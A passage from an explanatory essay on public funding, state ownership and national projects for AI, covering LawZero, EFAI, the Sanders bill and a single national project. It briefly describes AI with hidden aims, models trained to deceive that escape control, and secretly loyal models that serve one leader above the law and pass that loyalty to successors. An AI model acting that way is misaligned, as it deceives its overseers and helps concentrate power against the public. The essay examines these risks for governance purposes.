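LawZero started with about $30 million from donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. OpenAI lost that much about every five hours in the second quarter of 2026. Bengio and colleagues introduced the Scientist AI in an early 2025 paper that is mainly a research plan. Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that the work had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution, but LawZero has not yet publicly shown that its guard can supervise a frontier agent.

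OpenAI also began as a nonprofit funded by donors, and it took investors' money when it needed more computing power. LawZero can avoid doing the same as long as it doesn't try to build the most capable models. If its guard turns out to need a frontier-sized model, LawZero will have to find a government to pay for one or a company willing to lend one.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

In the 1990s, public researchers competed with a company to read all human DNA. The Human Genome Project began in 1990, with a budget of about $3 billion, and planned to finish by 2005. Governments and charities paid for it, and from 1996 its main laboratories agreed to publish new data within 24 hours. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera, that planned to finish in three years for about a tenth of the cost and sell access to the data.

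The public project sped up almost immediately. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding within days. By autumn the project had brought its finishing date forward to 2003, and it soon promised a rough draft by spring 2000. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000.

Quality suffered for a while, and the public draft had roughly 150,000 gaps. The public project kept working after the race ended, and the version it published in 2004 had only 341 gaps, while Celera turned to developing drugs. Leaders of the public project argued that Celera's draft had relied heavily on their free data, but Celera's scientists disputed this.

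Public researchers who stood to make no money from the human genome raced as soon as a competitor appeared, and published a rougher first version than they had planned. This did little harm, because gaps in a draft genome can't hurt anyone and they could fill them later. If a public AI laboratory reacted the same way to OpenAI or Anthropic, it might not get the chance to fix its first attempt.

The case for public research looks stronger when it comes to data access. For up to two years, Celera controlled the data on about 1,700 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Companies had to pay to see the data, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams compared the number of scientific papers and diagnostic tests that followed for these genes and for genes that had been public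 from the start. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, and that the difference persisted after the data became free.

Not every restriction has that effect. Sampat and Williams (2019) found that patents on human genes had no measurable effect on later research, possibly because a patent makes the invention public.

If safety research resembles genetics, a company that keeps a useful safety method to itself, even briefly, could hold back later work for years. A public laboratory that published such methods would prevent that loss. Secrecy about capability research could also reduce follow-up work. That reduction was a pure loss in genetics, but it might make an intelligence explosion slower and safer.

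### Slow decisions, lost staff and dangerous findings

Time is a serious problem for any new international laboratory. If governments began negotiating now and took as long as CERN's founders, they would complete the treaty in mid-2031, more than three years after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher (March 2028). CFG would avoid a new treaty by using a Joint Undertaking, an existing legal form for EU research partnerships. The Human Genome Project also shows that an established public project can change its plans within months. Slow decisions also have advantages when a laboratory is considering whether to start a dangerous training run.

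Pay is another obstacle. CFG's average of €500,000 per employee is generous for a public body, but Juijn and colleagues note that frontier companies offer their best researchers millions of dollars in shares. They think computing power would attract people, since many academics joined companies to test ideas on a larger scale. That argument was more convincing when a European laboratory could hope to have as many chips as its rivals. Worried employees of frontier companies might be easier to recruit, and some can now afford a pay cut. But the companies may become less careful if their most cautious people leave. Ho and colleagues also see a risk in drawing safety researchers away from frontier developers.

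A public laboratory that tries to reach the frontier may also make the race worse. In Gan's main scenario, a fourth competitor makes a catastrophe more likely. A laboratory that explores neglected methods, as Juijn and colleagues suggest, would put less pressure on the companies at first. But if one of those methods worked well, the companies would copy it, which would help only if the method made AI safer and not just more capable.

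CERN can publish everything because a measurement of the Higgs boson doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Publishing all AI research would end the race between companies in Gan's model, but in reality it would also give dangerous methods to anyone with enough chips. CFG and Brundage would both keep some work secret. Brundage also suggests dividing up the secrets so that a single leak reveals only part of them, but admits that dividing them too much could make the project impossible for outsiders to trust.

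### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Some critics think governments should inspect existing laboratories instead of building one. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments would first agree to ban a few practices, such as letting AI improve itself without human control. An inspectorate would then check whether developers complied.

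A well-funded public or nonprofit laboratory could help if the main problem is that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, because solving that requires more research, but it would change little if the main problem is that nobody can make companies stop when they should. Inspectors would also be far cheaper than a laboratory. The IAEA's regular budget is around €400 million a year, whereas CFG's plan would cost about €10 billion.

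The idea has support among the companies. At a summit in India in February 2026, Hassabis and Sam Altman both called for a body modelled on the IAEA, and Dario Amodei called for enforceable limits.

The IAEA's record is mixed. It failed to discover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and later gained stronger powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. The agency can report a violation, but governments have to decide what to do about it. AI inspectors would have the same weakness. Large data centres are hard to hide, which would help them, but a model is easy to copy and nobody has a reliable test for hidden aims.

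Governments could support a laboratory like LawZero and also pursue an international agreement, since the laboratory could develop the tests that inspectors need. But an agreement takes political effort, and governments find it easier to announce a new laboratory than to tell companies to stop.

### What governments have paid for

The closest thing to a CERN for AI so far is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which European leaders launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists its founders as the European Commission, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. It will be an open, nonprofit laboratory that studies new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start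 in the second quarter of 2027.

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory will get 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. That is about 3% of the 400,000 AI chips CFG thought necessary, counting two for each superchip in its plan.

Private partners have promised EFAI €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), while governments contribute computing time. Cairne considers government-only funding one of CERN's essential features, and EFAI lacks it. The private share may also be EFAI's least reliable income. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, argues that EU technology programmes tend to reach their targets when the EU buys something itself and to miss them when they depend on private investors.

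The EU has offered much more money for computing power than for a laboratory. In July 2026 it invited companies to bid for €10 billion to build seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that only about €1 billion of the total was firmly committed at the time.

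Other governments have also concentrated on giving their own researchers and companies access to chips:

| Country | Programme | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Computing power for researchers and companies, announced in 2024 | C$2 billion |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, which pays for shared chips and Indian models | About $1.2 billion over five years |
| Britain | Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol | £225 million |

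Switzerland has gone further. In 2025 two of its public universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with fully public training data and methods. It was much less capable than the leading commercial models, so it put no competitive pressure on them. None of these programmes requires any company to slow down.

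## Would state ownership or a national project be safer?

None of these public laboratories can order OpenAI or Anthropic to stop a training run, but a government that owned the companies could. In 2026, politicians on the left and right proposed that the US government own part of the AI industry, mostly so that the public would share the profits. Whether ownership would also make a catastrophe less likely depends on who receives the profits and who makes the decisions, and the proposals differ on both.

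| Arrangement | Who receives the profit | Who makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Passive public shareholding | Mostly private investors, partly the public | The company's managers |
| Controlling public stake | The public and private investors | Directors chosen by the state, alone or with investors |
| Nationalised laboratories | The state, which also bears the losses | Officials, though the laboratories may still compete |
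| Single government-run project | The state | One chain of command |

A government can also have control over a company with hardly any claim on its profit. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), a campaign plan, would have the public choose just over half the directors of every frontier company and leave the shares with investors.

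### A shareholder with a reason to hurry

Sam Altman first suggested a public shareholding to President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The companies would give the shares voluntarily, and the returns might pay for a dividend to every household. In June 2026 Trump said of such a partnership that "It would be a beautiful thing." Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported the following month that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company and wanted its rivals to do the same. None had agreed, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

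At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. The offer became public days after Washington delayed the release of GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. If the government already owned the stake and expected such a delay to lower OpenAI's value by a tenth, it would expect to lose about $4.3 billion by protecting the public. If OpenAI's value grew to $3 trillion, the expected loss would be $15 billion.

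This conflict isn't entirely new, because the government already taxes company profits at 21%. For every extra $100 that a company earns and pays full tax on, the government would be better off by:

| Public shareholding | Tax | Share of the remaining profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21 | $0 | $21 |
| 5% | $21 | $3.95 | $24.95 |
| 50% | $21 | $39.50 | $60.50 |

A 5% stake adds less than a fifth to the financial interest the government already has through taxes, while a 50% stake nearly triples it. But shares may affect officials more than you would expect from these figures, because a company that makes losses pays little tax but can still have very valuable shares.

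The U.S. government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how attractive a rising share price can be to a government. The White House has boasted that the gain is a windfall for taxpayers. But the public can't easily track it. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) found that the stake's rise from $8.9 billion to $42 billion appeared in no budget document.

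In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that a public fund would develop the same incentives as private investors. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake would double too, so its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as anyone. Norway's oil-funded wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and they think this has held back climate action instead of making the companies greener.

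They would rather tax AI and build public models to compete with the private ones. A tax on data centres' energy use would also bring in less if AI grew more slowly, so the government would still have some conflict of interest. But officials would not own an asset that loses value whenever they enforce a rule.

### Bernie Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to have control as well as money. His June 2026 bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robots. Each would pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the government half the company. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the government. If the company were worth $1,000, each old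 share would fall from $10 to $5. Google and other companies with large businesses outside AI would have 90 days to split off those businesses.

A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, although the Supreme Court has weakened such protections since 2020. The commission would appoint as many directors to each company's board as its shares allowed.

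These directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it, which is stronger protection than the directors of a public benefit corporation have. The bill also overrides company charters and gives the government half of every class of shares. At Anthropic, this would apparently mean creating a second Class T share, so the Long-Term Benefit Trust could no longer elect most of the board by itself.

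In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". With half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but not pass one. It could probably stop a merger or a large share issue. To slow research, it would need the support of at least one private shareholder or director, or would have to threaten to block other proposals.

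In Gan's race model, an owner with a half stake in each of three competing companies wouldn't care which one won the prize. If that owner set the speed for all three, it would choose the common rule, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing companies. Voting for the same limit on the speed of research at OpenAI and Anthropic might well break that rule. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, since all of the government's directors would have the same goals, and worries that competition would suffer. That worry is reasonable for products and prices, but coordination on dangerous research is the main safety benefit that public ownership could bring, so the bill would need an exception for it.

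The dividend, however, creates pressure against slowing down. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and proposes to pay out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 for each American. If a slowdown halved the companies' value, the payment would drop to about $500. Voters would see the smaller cheque every year but would have no way to see whether the slowdown had prevented a catastrophe.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but a new version would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

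### What the critics say

Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, set out the legal objection for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Legal scholar Ilya Somin, whom they cite, considers the bill an obvious confiscation, even if Congress calls it a tax. Courts rarely treat taxes as confiscation, but this tax would be very unusual. If the companies won, the government might have to pay the full $7 trillion, about as much as it spends in a year. The public would then have bought the shares at the market price and gained only the control that comes with them.

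Voluntary gifts of shares raise a different problem because, as Huddleston and DeHaven point out, a company that depends on the government for contracts and permits is less free to refuse. Once the government owned shares, it might enforce rules less strictly, buy from the companies it partly owned and make it harder for newcomers to compete. It could also influence what chatbots tell people or try to get users' data.

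The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* warns that a government that is customer, regulator and shareholder at once will end up directing whole industries. It presents an AI "aligned with political power" as the greatest danger. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, reacted similarly to Sanders's plan, saying that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

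R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is mainly concerned with innovation. It argues that competing companies try many ideas and discover which ones work, whereas officials would have to pick the winners in advance. This is a good argument about most products, but it is weaker for a system that its developers can't control, because testing a bad idea could cause a catastrophe.

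The fear that state ownership would merge political and corporate power is harder to answer. A private company that breaks the law can face a prosecutor, a regulator and a hostile press. If the company belongs to the state, the people who should restrain it may share its interests. In the United States, publicly owned utilities break pollution rules more often than private ones and are less likely to be penalized.

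### Picking up failed companies

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders also proposed full nationalisation, but only for companies that investors no longer want. They suggested splitting each failed company in two. Its researchers would work in a national laboratory under Congress, and local or regional bodies would run its data centres like a water or electricity supply. The laboratories would try to make AI useful instead of replacing people with AGI, and would limit training according to its costs and benefits for the public.

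Such laboratories would have no investors to impress, but they might still compete for budgets and prestige. The United States set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos. Schneier and Sanders would also cut salaries to civil service levels, so staff might leave and continue the same work elsewhere.

The plan would also come too late if a successful company led the intelligence explosion. Three months after the essay appeared, Anthropic completed its record share sale. Taking over Anthropic and OpenAI at their recent valuations would cost the government more than $2.3 trillion if it had to compensate the owners.

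State ownership could be more useful after a slowdown. If a pacing law made a frontier company unprofitable, the government could take it over, keep its safety researchers together, and prevent the owner from selling its models to the highest bidder. A government that had prepared for such a takeover might also find it easier to impose the law, because it could do so without letting the company collapse.

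Full nationalisation has an American precedent. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, writes that President Wilson put the telephone and telegraph lines under the Post Office in June 1918 and that private owners got them back about a year later. Congress had authorised that takeover. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without authorisation from Congress, the Supreme Court made him return them, so a president probably could not take over a frontier company during a crisis without Congress's approval.

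### Control without ownership

Governments may not need to own AI laboratories to make them safer. "Soft nationalisation" usually means the state gradually gains control of private laboratories through contracts, security rules, export controls and limits on releases. (R Street uses the same term for public shareholdings and profit-sharing.) *Soft Nationalization* argues that these tools could meet most of the government's security needs, and that ownership might add too little to justify the legal and political difficulties.

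The US government used several such tools in 2026. An executive order in June asked companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. The government also delayed GPT-5.6 and, as Deutscher reports, imposed and later lifted export controls on an Anthropic model. Officials influenced who could use the most capable systems, and when, without taking ownership of any company.

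The same power can weaken a company's restrictions. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to change its product to meet the Pentagon's demands in a dispute over military use. Huddleston and DeHaven write that the government then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", although it could have cancelled the contract and found another supplier. The administration denied that it had retaliated unlawfully.

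Soft nationalisation makes AI safer only if the officials in charge want more caution than the companies do. If officials control only what companies release, the race largely continues. To slow the research itself, they would have to inspect training and internal use, which requires far more technical staff than reviewing finished products.

### The case for one national project

A single project could end the contest between American companies. If three of them faced an equally advanced Chinese company, merging the three would lower the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario from 81% to 53%, which would still leave a catastrophe more likely than not. If China were too far behind to matter, the project could go as slowly as the common rule requires. The benefit of a merger depends heavily on how close the foreign rival is. (The model also assumes that the project cares about the danger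 at least as much as the companies did.)

A single project could also pause more easily. Three companies that wanted to stop together would have to trust each other and worry about antitrust law, but the director of a national project could order a pause. The project wouldn't lose customers to a domestic rival during that time, and its funding could continue, so safety researchers could keep working with the most capable models.

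A government with the power to pause AI development might not use it. NASA's managers could have postponed Challenger's launch in 1986, but they went ahead. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Politicians who funded a project for that purpose would probably treat a long pause as failure.

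Another common argument for a national project is better security. A government can screen staff, guard buildings and use intelligence about foreign hackers. If the project didn't sell access to its models, rivals could not train their own models on its outputs, which is one way Chinese companies now keep up. If these measures made the project's lead last longer, there would be more time for safety work.

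In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, are less sure that a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend, but it might provoke larger attacks earlier. The government could also help several private companies protect themselves. They are equally unsure how a single project would affect the American lead. Pooling chips could lengthen it, while bureaucracy and the loss of competition could shorten it. They find it very unclear whether a single project would be better overall, but their best guess is that it would be worse, because it would concentrate too much power.

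### Secrecy and the military

A national project would probably be secret, and secrecy would remove many of the checks that companies face today. Customers would not find faults in the models, investors would not receive a prospectus, and outside evaluators might never get in. Employees who disclosed classified information could go to prison as well as lose their jobs. Congress could appoint inspectors with security clearances, but the inspectors would have to understand the research and be willing to contradict the people running it.

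The armed forces might also influence what the project built. A commercial model has to be useful to programmers and banks, whereas a military one may have to find weaknesses in enemy networks or help direct weapons. Training a system to deceive and defeat opponents could make it more dangerous if it escaped control. Putting a civilian agency in charge might not prevent this, because a president who believed AI would decide the next war would be unlikely to keep the military out.

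Other countries would have to guess what a national project was for. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI could lead China to start its own project or sabotage the American one. A single site or a few large data centres would also be an obvious target. China has less reason to fear several companies that sell to the whole world than a secret project meant to give the United States lasting dominance.

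On the other hand, a national project could make an agreement easier to reach. Chinese negotiators would have one organisation to deal with, and inspectors would have fewer places to check. But both governments would have to open their most secret laboratories to inspectors, which would be hard to accept because a national project is meant to keep its work secret from the other side.

### Who would control the project?

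Dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policies, and enough of them refusing can bring a ruler down. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways:

- **Open loyalty.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader above the law.
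- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside the project could train a model to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could use systems that nobody else had to plan a seizure of power, hack opponents or design weapons.

A private company could do some of this too. Its chief executive might hide a loyalty in a model that the army later bought, and government oversight would be the natural defence. But a national project would put the best AI under the same people who already command the army and the police, with no domestic rival able to detect what they were doing. In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman by threatening to leave. Staff would have much less power to refuse orders in a project where AI did most of the research.

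More projects make a coup harder but may make an accident more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each project has a 5% chance of producing a model with a dangerous hidden aim. With a single project, that is also the chance that the government's only supplier is compromised. With three independent projects, the chance that all three are compromised is

0.05³ = 0.0125%,

but the chance that at least one of them is compromised rises to

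1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

A single project is safer if one bad model is enough to cause a catastrophe, but three are much safer if a plotter needs every available model to cooperate. Real projects are not fully independent, because they copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so having several helps less than the 0.0125% figure implies. Whether centralising looks wise depends largely on how one weighs the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of a coup.

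Some of the danger depends on how a government sets up the project. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, independent audits for secret loyalties, and access to powerful systems for several institutions. A government could give Congress and the courts their own access to the project's models so they could check what the president was doing. It could also buy AI for the armed forces from more than one supplier, but not if only one project were allowed to build it.

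### A national lead or an international halt?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless development stops, compared a national project with other possible futures in 2025. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher describe four scenarios:

1. The United States runs a national project, reaches advanced AI first and uses its lead to control development elsewhere.
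2. Governments regulate lightly, and private companies continue to set the pace.
3. Countries deter each other from going too far by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects.
4. Countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, which the paper calls an "off switch", and then agree to a halt.

Barnett and Scher prefer the last. A national project could remove the commercial race and still end in disaster, because it has to keep its lead, avoid a war, control its AI and prevent its own leaders from abusing it. If each of these had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of achieving all four would be only about 41%. (The 80% is invented.)

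An international halt would also be difficult. Governments might never agree to one, and if they did, they would have to find hidden chips, punish cheating and maintain the agreement for years. If the halt collapsed early, countries would be back in a race, perhaps with more chips than before. But if a national project lost control of a superintelligent system, or its leaders used one to seize power, the damage might be irreversible.

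A government could start a national project and still keep the option of a halt, for instance by letting foreign inspectors count its chips and by writing down beforehand what would make it stop. Congress would have to impose those conditions, and the protections against a coup, before the project produced anything decisive, because a president who already controlled the most powerful AI would have little reason to accept them.
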